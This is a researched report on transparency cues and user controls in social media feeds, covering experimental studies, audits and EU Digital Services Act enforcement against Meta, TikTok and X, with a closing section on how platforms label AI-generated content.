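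These results don't mean that platforms should reveal less. Trust was highest among learners who read the first message and got roughly the grade they expected, but that message was the least accurate of the three because it left out the algorithm's correction. The distrust of learners who saw the peer grades may also have been reasonable. Kizilcec cites earlier research in which only 66% of median peer grades came within 10% of the instructor's grade.

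On social media, the closest equivalent is a notice that the platform has removed a user's post. The user has lost something, so they have a reason to read the notice carefully. An unexpected cooking video rarely matters as much, so explaining why it appeared may do little to raise or lower trust.

### What people learn from an explanation

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment on different ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less helpful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or whether the system behaved sensibly and consistently.

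This division is unsurprising, because a paragraph about ranking is enough to tell people that Facebook ranks posts and that their own behaviour plays a part. But a panel about one post doesn't show what Facebook left out, which people would need to see to judge whether it ranked this morning's posts well. Eslami's participants saw this when they compared their feeds with everything their friends had posted. Nor does the panel show many decisions side by side, which people would need to judge consistency.

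Some people may also get more out of an explanation than others. Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, showed 120 participants short scenarios with the kinds of explanation that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X give. Participants rated the explanations on measures including clarity, trust, satisfaction and how far they could act on them. Those with greater algorithmic literacy, an understanding of what platform algorithms do, gave more favourable ratings. This literacy mattered more than the platform or style of explanation. Most participants found the explanations satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclosed how their algorithms work.

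Alam and colleagues conclude that better interfaces cannot solve the problem alone, because people need literacy to interpret what they read. If they are right, cues mainly help those who already know most. But literacy was not randomly assigned, and people who know about algorithms may differ in other ways, such as education or interest in technology. Researchers also define and measure literacy in many different ways, according to *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* (Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, 2025). A questionnaire that asks people how well they understand algorithms may mostly measure confidence, which had no significant relationship with accuracy in the Facebook settings survey. Confident people might also rate any explanation as clear.

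Design may still matter despite this result. The four platforms give fairly similar explanations, so comparing them reveals little about how well an unusually good explanation would work. Someone who knows nothing about ranking might still understand an explanation such as "You watched three bread videos yesterday", with a link to the videos.

Short scenarios also can't show whether people would notice an explanation, because the researcher puts it in front of them. Participants judge an explanation written for an imaginary user, so they can't compare it with their own history, as a real user might when TikTok credits them with comments they never made. They read it once, with nothing at stake, whereas people see the same few sentences on their phones for years. Participants who call an explanation clear may still have misunderstood it. The people who misunderstood Facebook's "partners" setting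 and switched it off presumably thought its name was clear.

### Explanations with nothing in them

People can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a copying machine. For a small request of five pages, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% when the researcher said they had to make copies.

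Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got detailed ones about calories and nutritional values, and a third got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

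| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row is more troubling, because some people served the mother a meal she disliked on the basis of an empty reason. But with ten people per group, chance would produce a difference as large as 0 versus 4 about 9% of the time. All the participants had a background in information technology, so they were not typical users.

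The empty explanation also had some content. People read that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it, and four people chose the salad because they wanted the best result. They may have responded to that promise more than to the word "because". People believed both the empty and the detailed explanation, even though the app was a mock-up that calculated nothing and the process described in the detailed explanation didn't exist.

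Empty or misleading explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide, with help from an AI system, whether a song had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some got bogus explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the system had reached its answer. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group that got no explanation, and participants generally tended towards their own intuition. They had opinions about songs and could compare the explanation with what they heard, while a user wondering why TikTok chose a video has less to check an explanation against.

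### Controls with no effect

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found a similar effect for feed controls. Participants viewed a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were. Some sliders worked, while others randomised the feed. People were more satisfied when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match the setting, they often blamed themselves, so a platform can't rely on complaints to find broken controls.

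The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. A larger experiment by a team that included Vaccaro found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for one minute. They randomly gave people a working slider, a fake slider, a button that swapped the first two threads, no control, or no control and a feed in random order. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale. Two follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users and their own feeds also found a small effect.

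Only about 30% of the people who had a control used it. Satisfaction rose slightly among those who moved a slider, whether it was working or fake, but neither swapping threads nor the random order had a practical effect. Hsu and colleagues infer that satisfaction depends on expecting the slider to improve the feed, since clicking alone was not enough. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not adjust for.

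The earlier result may have been larger because Vaccaro's team showed only ten posts at a time. People could see others only by moving the slider, so even a random slider was useful. In the later experiment, people could keep scrolling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, a series of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, also casts doubt on strong versions of the idea. It found that when a choice makes no real difference, having it rarely makes people feel more likely to get the outcome they prefer.

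Fake controls therefore seem less powerful than they did in 2018. But satisfaction still can't show that a platform's controls are good, because average satisfaction was about the same with the fake slider as with the working one.

Suppose people rate a feed 4.0 without a slider, 4.5 with a fake one and 4.6 with a working one. A company that compared only the working slider with no slider would report a gain of 0.6 points, but only 0.1 of that would come from what the slider does. For the same reason, Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a group that gets an empty explanation. The same three-way comparison would be just as useful for a "Not interested" button.

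Satisfaction can also fall when a cue accurately informs people. Some Facebook users in the 2015 study were angry to learn that a filter had hidden their friends' posts. Even two subjective measures can rank the same designs differently. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested two changes to the TikTok feed. Having to press play on each video significantly increased people's sense of agency and made them less likely to lose track of time. Dividing the feed into pages had weaker effects, but participants liked it best.

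Asking people to predict what a control will do is a better test of understanding. The eight people who expected Facebook's settings to reduce the number of ads would have failed it, however pleased they were to find those settings.

### Reports designed with users

People can still say what they would like to know, even if they are poor judges of whether an explanation is true. In *This is Transparency to Me*, a study from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria (2022) worked with 30 casual social media users to design a report on recommendation algorithms. In individual sessions, participants first did design activities to explore what the report should contain. Luria's team then turned their ideas into four sketches and asked the same people to comment on them. Each sketch covered a different topic: the user's own activity, the platform's inferences about the user, how the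 algorithm worked, and the movement of data on and off the platform.

Participants wanted to know what data the platform collected or bought, what it inferred from that data, whom it shared the data with, and whether they could change any of this. They disliked general phrases such as "to improve user experiences" and asked for specific examples, such as seeing a post because they followed a particular cosmetics brand. They most liked visual, personal designs that let them adjust the algorithm and see what happened.

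The users were more interested in why they saw what they saw than in what the platform had filtered out. But many of the Facebook users in the 2015 study hadn't known there was a filter, and people are unlikely to ask about something they don't know exists, so a report built only from users' requests could leave out what would surprise them most.

Luria says that the sketches were meant to start a conversation, and that design research of this kind doesn't try to confirm hypotheses. The participants were also commenting on ideas that they and others like them had suggested, with a researcher listening. Their comments don't show whether they would open such a report at home, and most people couldn't consider opening one without a link in the feed.

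### Labels like those on food

Other researchers have proposed much shorter formats. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests "nutrition labels" for recommender systems, which would give standard figures in the way a food packet lists salt and protein. The difficulty is to find an equivalent of the gram. One candidate is normalised impressions, which measure how widely a platform shows an author's posts after allowing for how many followers they have and how often they post:

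normalised impressions = impressions / (followers × posts)

A bakery with 1,000 followers that posts ten times and gets 2,000 impressions would score 0.2. A newspaper with 100,000 followers that posts 100 times and gets 5 million impressions would score 0.5. The newspaper gets 2,500 times as many impressions in total, but only 2.5 times as many per follower per post.

That is useful to someone studying which authors a platform favours. But 0.5 means little to an ordinary user without a recommended amount. The essay acknowledges that recommender systems have no equivalent of the scientific agreement on a balanced diet, or of the authorities that enforce food labels. A feed also changes constantly, so the essay suggests dashboards more than a fixed label. Dashboards might suit journalists and regulators better than ordinary users.

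*Design Transparency Labels* (Graziosi and Passarella, 2026) places cues closer to the moment of use. In its YouTube mock-up, a yellow warning box appears after a video ends to show that autoplay is on. Tapping it opens a panel with the number of videos that have played in a row and a switch to turn autoplay off. A similar label on Facebook would open a list of the main factors behind the feed, with ways to edit them. To avoid blame, the wording is "4 videos autoplayed so far" rather than a remark about watching too long.

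These labels would rate very highly in Guo and Wei's codebook because they are co-present, concrete and attached to an action. But Graziosi and Passarella did not test them on users. They modelled the labels on cookie notices, which many websites have designed to steer people towards "Accept". People may also learn to ignore a yellow box they see after every video. Monge Roffarello and De Luca's experiment raises doubt about whether labels are needed, because it changed autoplay itself. A platform that wanted people to feel more in control could require them to press play instead of adding a label.

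### Does interaction depth predict use?

It is plausible that people use a cue less when it takes more taps to reach, but the evidence is thin. Guo and Wei measured how many taps cues took to reach, but not how often people used them. Mozilla's YouTube experiment comes closest to a direct test. People who had a button on each recommendation gave feedback about twice as often as those who had to use YouTube's menu. But the button was also more visible and had a different name, so saving a click may not explain the whole difference.

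Hsu and colleagues also collected data on Facebook that could test whether people use settings less when the route to them is longer. They recorded the shortest route to each setting and later noted which settings 35 people had changed, but they reported use by settings page, not by length of route. Their published results fit the idea that longer routes reduce use. While 86% of participants had unfollowed someone, which they could do without visiting the settings, only about 35% had changed something that existed only on the ad preferences page. But people may care more about whose posts they see than about ad categories.

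Use of a control can also vary a lot at the same depth. The Twitter slider sat beside the feed, so people could use it without opening anything first. About 30% did so in the main experiment, where the feed showed posts on topics they had picked from a list. In the follow-ups, where regular Twitter users browsed their own feeds, at least 60% used it. People probably have more reason to adjust a feed they will return to, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

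A platform could settle whether the number of taps matters by placing the same explanation zero, one or two taps away for randomly chosen users and counting how many read or open it. If 2% open a panel two taps away and 4% open one a single tap away, about 1,140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outside researchers could do this on the web with a browser extension, as Mozilla did, though not easily in the mobile apps where Guo and Wei counted their taps. They should then ask those who opened the panel what it meant, since some of the extra openings will be accidental.

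## What happened when European law required cues

Companies chose most of the designs in the studies so far and could withdraw them at any time. They have less freedom in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires several transparency cues and bans manipulative interfaces. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Auditors, regulators and Dutch judges have since had to decide whether particular menus and buttons comply.

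### Four duties on the screen

Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. Article 26 requires a platform to mark each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and make the main targeting criteria easy to reach from the ad. It also bans targeting based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

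Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main ranking parameters in their terms and conditions. If they offer more than one way of ranking, users must be able to switch between them directly in the section where the ranked content appears. Article 38 covers only very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. That option can use an order other than newest first. For example, a list of the most-watched videos in a country would qualify if everyone there got the same list.

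| Article | What an observer can measure on screen | What the screen can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 25, no deceptive design | Steps and prominence of each option, repeated prompts, whether a choice resets | Whether the design misleads people |
| 26, advertising | Ad label, names of advertiser and payer, taps from the ad to the targeting criteria | Whether the panel names the criteria that mattered |
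| 27, ranking parameters and options | Text in the terms, taps from each feed to the switch | Whether switching changes the ranking as described |
| 38, non-profiling feed | Which ranked sections offer such an option | Whether that option ignores the user's data |

Average coverage is the wrong measure of compliance with Article 38. An app that ranks posts in five sections and offers a non-profiling option in four has 80% coverage but still breaks the law in the fifth.

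Article 27 makes interaction depth legally relevant but sets no maximum. The switch must be "directly and easily accessible", which could mean one tap or three. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against the largest platforms, has not officially interpreted this requirement.

### The first official audits

Solarova and colleagues read four reports from the first round of the Act's yearly independent audits. The reports came out in late 2024 and covered August 2023 to June 2024. One accounting firm, EY, audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and another, KPMG, audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors tested feed options, protections for minors and the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data.

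On YouTube, EY inspected recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced the recommendations. On Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed only that users could find and change the feed option directly and easily. The two Meta reports are nearly identical, although the services differ. KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender systems.

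An auditor can confirm that a button exists and still learn little about its effect. Ana might choose a non-profiling feed and see the label at the top of her screen change, while the system still ranks videos by her viewing history. EY's check on Meta's services would not have detected this. Its check on YouTube might have, but a homepage changes with every refresh, so EY would have seen some difference before and after anyway. The sentence that Solarova and colleagues quote from the YouTube report mentions neither a comparison account whose setting stayed the same nor how much the homepage changed.

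The auditors' tests for sensitive data varied even more. EY found that YouTube's advertisers could not select sensitive categories, and that Meta's contracts made others responsible for the data used in a campaign. KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal whether a model had learned from people's browsing to find those with an illness, even if no one had selected that illness.

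KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the results reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' compliance. That seems likely, but KPMG audited only one of the four services, so the difference could simply be one firm's caution. The researchers also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

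### Simulating the users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors run scripted accounts for days or weeks and use conventional audits only for what those accounts cannot observe, such as a company's governance and security practices. An auditor would turn a legal question into a scenario, run accounts through it, and measure the platform's responses using a method fixed beforehand.

To test compliance with Article 38, researchers could give some accounts a history of cooking videos and others a history of football videos, keeping location and followed accounts the same. They would then switch every account to the non-profiling feed. If that feed ignores viewing history, two cooking accounts should share no more posts than a cooking account and a football account. If the overlap is 40% within each group but only 25% between the groups, the feed still depends on viewing history. This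 comparison also allows for randomness in the feeds, because chance affects both percentages.

The researchers' worked example is less convincing. It concerns Article 28, which bans profiling-based advertising to minors. Accounts aged 14 to 17 and accounts aged 18 to 25 would follow the same interests, for example for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts did not get significantly fewer ads matching their interests, the auditor would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

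An auditor using that rule could wrongly report that a law-abiding platform profiles minors. Suppose 15% of minors' ads match their interests by coincidence, compared with 25% of adults' ads. With 50 ads in each group, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so it would not be significant and the auditor would report profiling. The auditor could also miss profiling of minors if the platform profiles them noticeably less than adults. It would be better to compare minors with one another. If those who watch beauty videos get more beauty ads than those who watch gaming videos, the platform is probably using their behaviour, unless it is only matching ads to the video on the screen.

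The method also takes a lot of work. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor has to build software for each platform and adapt it for each question, that scripted behaviour remains artificial, and that other teams often struggle to reproduce the results. For example, the TikTok explanations that had cited comments from an account that never commented were no longer available when they wrote their paper.

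Proponents of auditing with simulated users say the method has the advantage of independence, because researchers and civil society groups can use it without the platform's help. But an accounting firm that TikTok paid to run the simulated users would still depend on TikTok for income. It would make sense to start with quicker tests and reserve simulated users for questions about what the ranking system does. In under a minute, an auditor can choose a feed, then close and reopen the app to see whether the choice persists. That test would have exposed the fault at the centre of the Dutch case against Meta.

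### Investigations, findings and decisions

Under the Act, the Commission first opens proceedings and may then issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest. The case may end with a decision that the company broke the law, with commitments that the Commission makes binding, or with no further action. News reports sometimes call any of these steps a ruling. A fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. National regulators run their own investigations, and individuals and organisations can sue.

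| Case | Latest step | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, choice of feed (Dutch courts) | Appeal ruling, 10 March 2026 | Provisional order in force, Meta's appeal to the Supreme Court filed |
| X, blue checkmark, ad repository and data access | 5 December 2025 | Decision and fine |
| TikTok, addictive design | 6 February 2026 | Preliminary findings |
| Facebook and Instagram, choice of feed (Irish regulator) | 5 May 2026 | Investigations opened |
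| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | 10 July 2026 | Preliminary findings |
| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings |
| Facebook and Instagram, reporting and appeals | 30 November 2026 | Binding commitments |
| Facebook and Instagram, scam ads | 3 December 2026 | Preliminary findings |

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Instagram and Facebook already had chronological feeds when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, a few weeks before a national election. Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules* reports that the option was behind the logo on Instagram and in a different menu on Facebook. The apps also went back to the feed based on profiling when someone reopened them or moved between sections. Bits of Freedom argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they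 are seeing and why, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election on 29 October, but also that it would need six to twelve months to change its apps. Fabbri points out that an order on those terms would have expired before Meta carried it out, and infers that the company did not intend to comply. That inference goes a little far, since companies often make alternative arguments in court, but Meta's estimate was too high. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling.

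The judges held that moving to another section of an app is not a decision to go back to profiling. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that they classed the feed's reset as a dark pattern under Article 25, because having to choose again each time tires people out and infringes their autonomy. Neither a single screenshot of the switch nor Guo and Wei's codebook, which has no attribute for whether a setting persists, would have recorded the reset.

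The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choices when they change sections or close the app. It also ordered Meta to provide direct access to the non-profiling option on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the Reels sections of both services. Instagram's iPhone home page was not on the list, so a researcher who tested only an iPhone would have missed one of the violations.

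EY had reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook, finding the control directly and easily accessible. The audit period ended 15 months before the ruling, and Facebook may have changed its screens in between. But the auditors' sentence, as Solarova and colleagues quote it, refers to "the online interface" in general, whereas Article 27 requires access from the specific section where posts are ranked. A menu elsewhere in the app could therefore meet the auditors' description without complying with Article 27.

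Meta announced an appeal and said it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*. Meta also argued that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not to national courts. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch voters voted without the required changes.

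By the time of the appeal ruling, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether the case was urgent and how large the penalty should be. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

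The judges also had to decide whether people would understand a small "v" beside the words "For You" on Instagram. Bits of Freedom argued that it did not show clearly enough that other feeds existed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found it plausible that people recognise the symbol as a dropdown menu. Many probably do, but the judgment cites no user tests. In the study of Facebook settings by Hsu and colleagues, every participant looked in at least one wrong place, so a court could reasonably ask for a short experiment. Watching thirty Instagram users try to leave the profiled feed would provide better evidence than the lawyers' arguments about the symbol.

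Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiling version lacked some essential functions. The appeal court did not rule on this because the group had not based a claim on it. A persistent option is less attractive if choosing it means giving up other parts of the app.

### Checking whether Meta complied

In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Bits of Freedom describes spending months testing Meta's apps with help from users and from technical and legal experts. The group first decided what a compliant screen could look like and then tested repeatedly. When a tester saw something else, it was hard to tell whether Meta was running an experiment, had a bug, or had carried out the order for only some users.

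About 4% of users still had the old screens two months after the January changes. Meta told the court that it needed this group to identify technical problems, and that it expected everyone in it to have the new version by mid-March. The judges gave this argument little weight because 4% is still a large number of people. A tester who checked 20 randomly chosen accounts would have had a 56% chance of finding an old screen, and would have needed 74 accounts to reach 95%.

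In August 2026 Bits of Freedom wrote that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders. It was still discussing with Meta whether the company had met them on time. Late compliance could be expensive because the penalty applies to each day without full compliance. If the 4% alone put Meta in breach from 1 January to 15 March, the penalty for those 74 days would be €7.4 million before any cap. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law but not reassess the facts.

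Fabbri asks whether users will take up the control that the law gives them, and notes that in August 2025 the Commission sought outside researchers to model, among other things, how often people switch to a non-profiling feed. The Dutch order offers an unusual chance to measure whether the new switch has changed what people do, because the order does not apply in Belgium or Germany. If, for example, use of the chronological feed rose from 2% to 5% of Dutch users after January and from 2% to 3% of Belgian users, the new design would have added about two percentage points. Meta could make a better comparison with the 4% of Dutch users who kept the old screens, provided it chose them at random.

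### The Irish investigations

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta under the Act because the company's European subsidiary is in Dublin. Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to it about the feeds in April 2025. On 5 May 2026 the regulator opened two formal investigations, which it announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). It is examining whether people can select and change their feed directly, easily and at any time, as Article 27 requires, and whether the interfaces manipulate people away from the non-profiling option, which would breach Article 25.

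The regulator said that its own reviews and an assessment of complaints had raised concerns, but it had not found a violation. The investigations do not cover Article 38, probably because only the Commission can enforce duties specific to very large platforms. The Irish regulator can examine how people reach the non-profiling feed and whether the design obstructs them, but it is largely up to the Commission to determine whether that feed is free of profiling.

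An Irish decision could have wider effects than the Dutch order because Meta's Irish subsidiary provides the services throughout the EU. Investigators could also obtain evidence that Bits of Freedom lacked, such as which users received which version of a screen and how many gave up before finding the switch.

### What counts as evidence for a regulator

Researchers have built many tools to detect deceptive interfaces automatically, often with regulators in mind. In interviews between January and April 2025, Rossi and Parkin asked nine practitioners in the EU who might use such tools what they needed. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and the others for a business, a policy-making organisation and a non-governmental organisation. The interviewers showed them examples ranging from public "walls of shame" to detectors based on language models.

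The practitioners needed proof of a specific legal violation, but they also had to be able to explain every step of an investigation, which many research tools don't allow. If a detector returned "obstruction, 87% confidence" for an Instagram screen, Meta's lawyers would ask what the program had examined, which rule it had applied and whether anyone could repeat the test.

A more useful record would be a video of a user in Dublin who selects the chronological feed at 10:02, closes the app, reopens it at 10:05 and gets the profiled feed. The record would include the app version and device, the original files in a form that reveals any later changes, and a reference to Article 27. The same result on 40 other accounts would make it harder to dismiss the reset as a bug.

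Regulators also can't pursue every violation. Rossi and Parkin describe choosing relatively few cases from the whole internet as a bottleneck. If an agency can open ten cases a year, a program that flags 10,000 suspicious screens may just give it more to sort through. Estimates of how many people each screen affects, or links to existing complaints, could help staff choose. The interviewees were open to working with academics, but investigations require confidentiality and scientists usually want to publish.

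The study's nine participants were recruited through personal contacts and can't represent every European agency, and the study concentrated on data and consumer protection. Still, their needs fit the experience of Bits of Freedom, which easily noticed a suspicious screen but struggled to establish why a particular user had received it, a problem that better image recognition would not have solved.

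### X's checkmark and ad repository

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first decision that a company had broken the Act, fining X €120 million over its blue checkmark, its advertising repository and researchers' access to data (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Anyone could buy the checkmark, which the Act did not require and which did not confirm who held the account. The Commission concluded that it deceived users and exposed them to scams, including impersonation. According to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), from the Polish communications regulator UKE, the Act does not require platforms to verify users, but the Commission objected to X marking accounts as verified without verifying them.

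The checkmark describes an account, not an automated decision, so it isn't strictly a transparency cue, but the same reasoning could apply to cues. If a platform voluntarily adds "You commented on similar videos" to a recommendation and the statement is false, it might not be able to defend itself by saying that no law required a reason under each video. A regulator would still have to show that the sentence deceived people or distorted their choices, which is harder than showing that it was untrue.

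The Act requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of their ads. The Commission found that X's archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, which prevented researchers and civil society organisations from examining possible threats. Guo and Wei would record a link from an ad to such an archive the same way whether or not the archive worked. To assess the link properly, a coder would have to follow it, search for the ad and note whether the entry named the advertiser and the targeting criteria.

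X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to fix the problems with the repository and data access, according to IRIS's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

### Reporting and appeals on Facebook and Instagram

The Act also requires platforms to let people report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. On 24 October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached both duties (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It objected to unnecessary steps, extra demands on people who reported content, and designs that could confuse or discourage them. The appeal screens did not appear to let users explain their case or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that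 TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta disputed the conclusions and said it had already updated its reporting options and appeals to comply (Particle News, *EU alleges Meta and TikTok breached the Digital Services Act*).

The case ended with commitments from Meta, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. It gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The October findings therefore remained preliminary, and the Commission did not fine Meta for these screens.

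The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has committed to letting people reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, and will no longer have to provide a legal explanation. Meta will fill in the name and web address for signed-in users and remove emotionally manipulative language, including advice to consult a lawyer before reporting. Anyone appealing a moderation decision will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

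The two-click limit is a legal cap on interaction depth, and the Act itself sets no such cap for feeds. Its effect depends on where the count starts and ends. If two clicks only open the form, while the earlier figure of 11 to 20 included filling it in, the improvement is smaller than it sounds. The teenagers in the study by Dong and colleagues also needed far more clicks to report a post than the shortest route required, so monitors should watch people make reports as well as count the steps on their own.

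Guo and Wei code contestability as yes or no, so an appeal link counts whether or not the user can say why the decision was wrong. This code can miss changes like the new text box, which lets users give their reasons. Under the old design, a person whose photograph of a historical painting had been removed as nudity could appeal but could not explain that it was a painting.

### Changing the default

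In its addictive design cases, the Commission has asked for something other than better information. Its preliminary findings against TikTok concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*, TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

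The Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta in July. It proposed that Meta switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender system less oriented towards engagement. Meta already had time-management tools, parental controls and pages of advice. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) explains that these seemed inadequate because people can easily dismiss the time tools, parents need skill and effort to use the controls, and the advice sits on a separate "safety centre" page.

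A default applies to everyone who does nothing, so changing it can affect more people than a disclosure, which works only if someone acts on it. If 5% of an app's 100,000 users ever change the autoplay setting, 95,000 will have autoplay when it starts on and 5,000 when it starts off. With autoplay on by default, a warning label would have to persuade another 90,000 people to turn it off to match the effect of switching the default. The real difference would be smaller, because people who miss autoplay have a good reason to look for the setting.

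A changed default protects someone who scrolls out of habit, but it inconveniences someone who plays videos while cooking and can't find how to turn autoplay back on. That person still needs a cue. The Dutch order was more limited. It left the profiled feed as the default but required Meta to respect a user's choice of a different feed.

Critics doubt that the Commission has the power to demand particular defaults. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that Articles 34 and 35, the basis for the addictive-design cases, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but mention neither autoplay nor infinite scroll. A company cannot be punished under a rule whose requirements it could not have foreseen. The Commission could have issued guidelines on these risks first, as it did on the protection of minors. Morgan accepts that compulsive use is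 a real harm and that action is overdue.

The objection is serious for fines over past conduct, but weaker against a design change that Meta or TikTok agrees to make. Morgan thinks the findings make most sense as an opening position in negotiating such a change. The decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings in that case. At that pace, decisions on addictive design would arrive in 2027 or later, not counting any appeals. By comparison, Meta's commitments on reporting and appeals took 13 months.

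The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, objects to the way TikTok recommends more of whatever people interact with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. A panel that truthfully told a distressed teenager "You watched similar videos" would describe that process without interrupting it. A "Sponsored" label on a fraudulent ad has the same limitation. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, issued on 3 December, presents preliminary findings about Meta's protection of users from scams.

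## Do the same measures work for AI assistants and AI-made content?

A feed selects from existing posts, whereas an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes a new answer to each question. Some assistants also act for their users, for example by ordering groceries. Assistants have their own transparency cues, such as warnings that an answer could be wrong, links to sources, labels on sponsored answers and notices that the assistant has remembered something about the user. They may also ask permission before they act and keep a log of what they did. Social media platforms attach "AI-generated" labels to some pictures and videos made with these systems.

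An AI label fits Guo and Wei's codebook fairly well because their governance category includes warnings about where content came from. But the label describes how a post was made and doesn't explain why it is in the feed. Coders can record the label's position in the usual way. According to Gulf News' *An AI wrote this (sort of)*, TikTok puts its label on the content itself, at depth zero. Meta puts "AI Info" under the user's name if AI made the whole post, but in a menu if someone only used AI to enhance it. YouTube normally uses the video's description panel and adds a prominent label to the player for sensitive topics.

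### How much AI-made content platforms label

Researchers can count missing labels only if they know which posts should have had them. For an audit in October 2025, the news site Indicator made its own AI images and videos and published them in 516 posts on five platforms over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

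Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI-made content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
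| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

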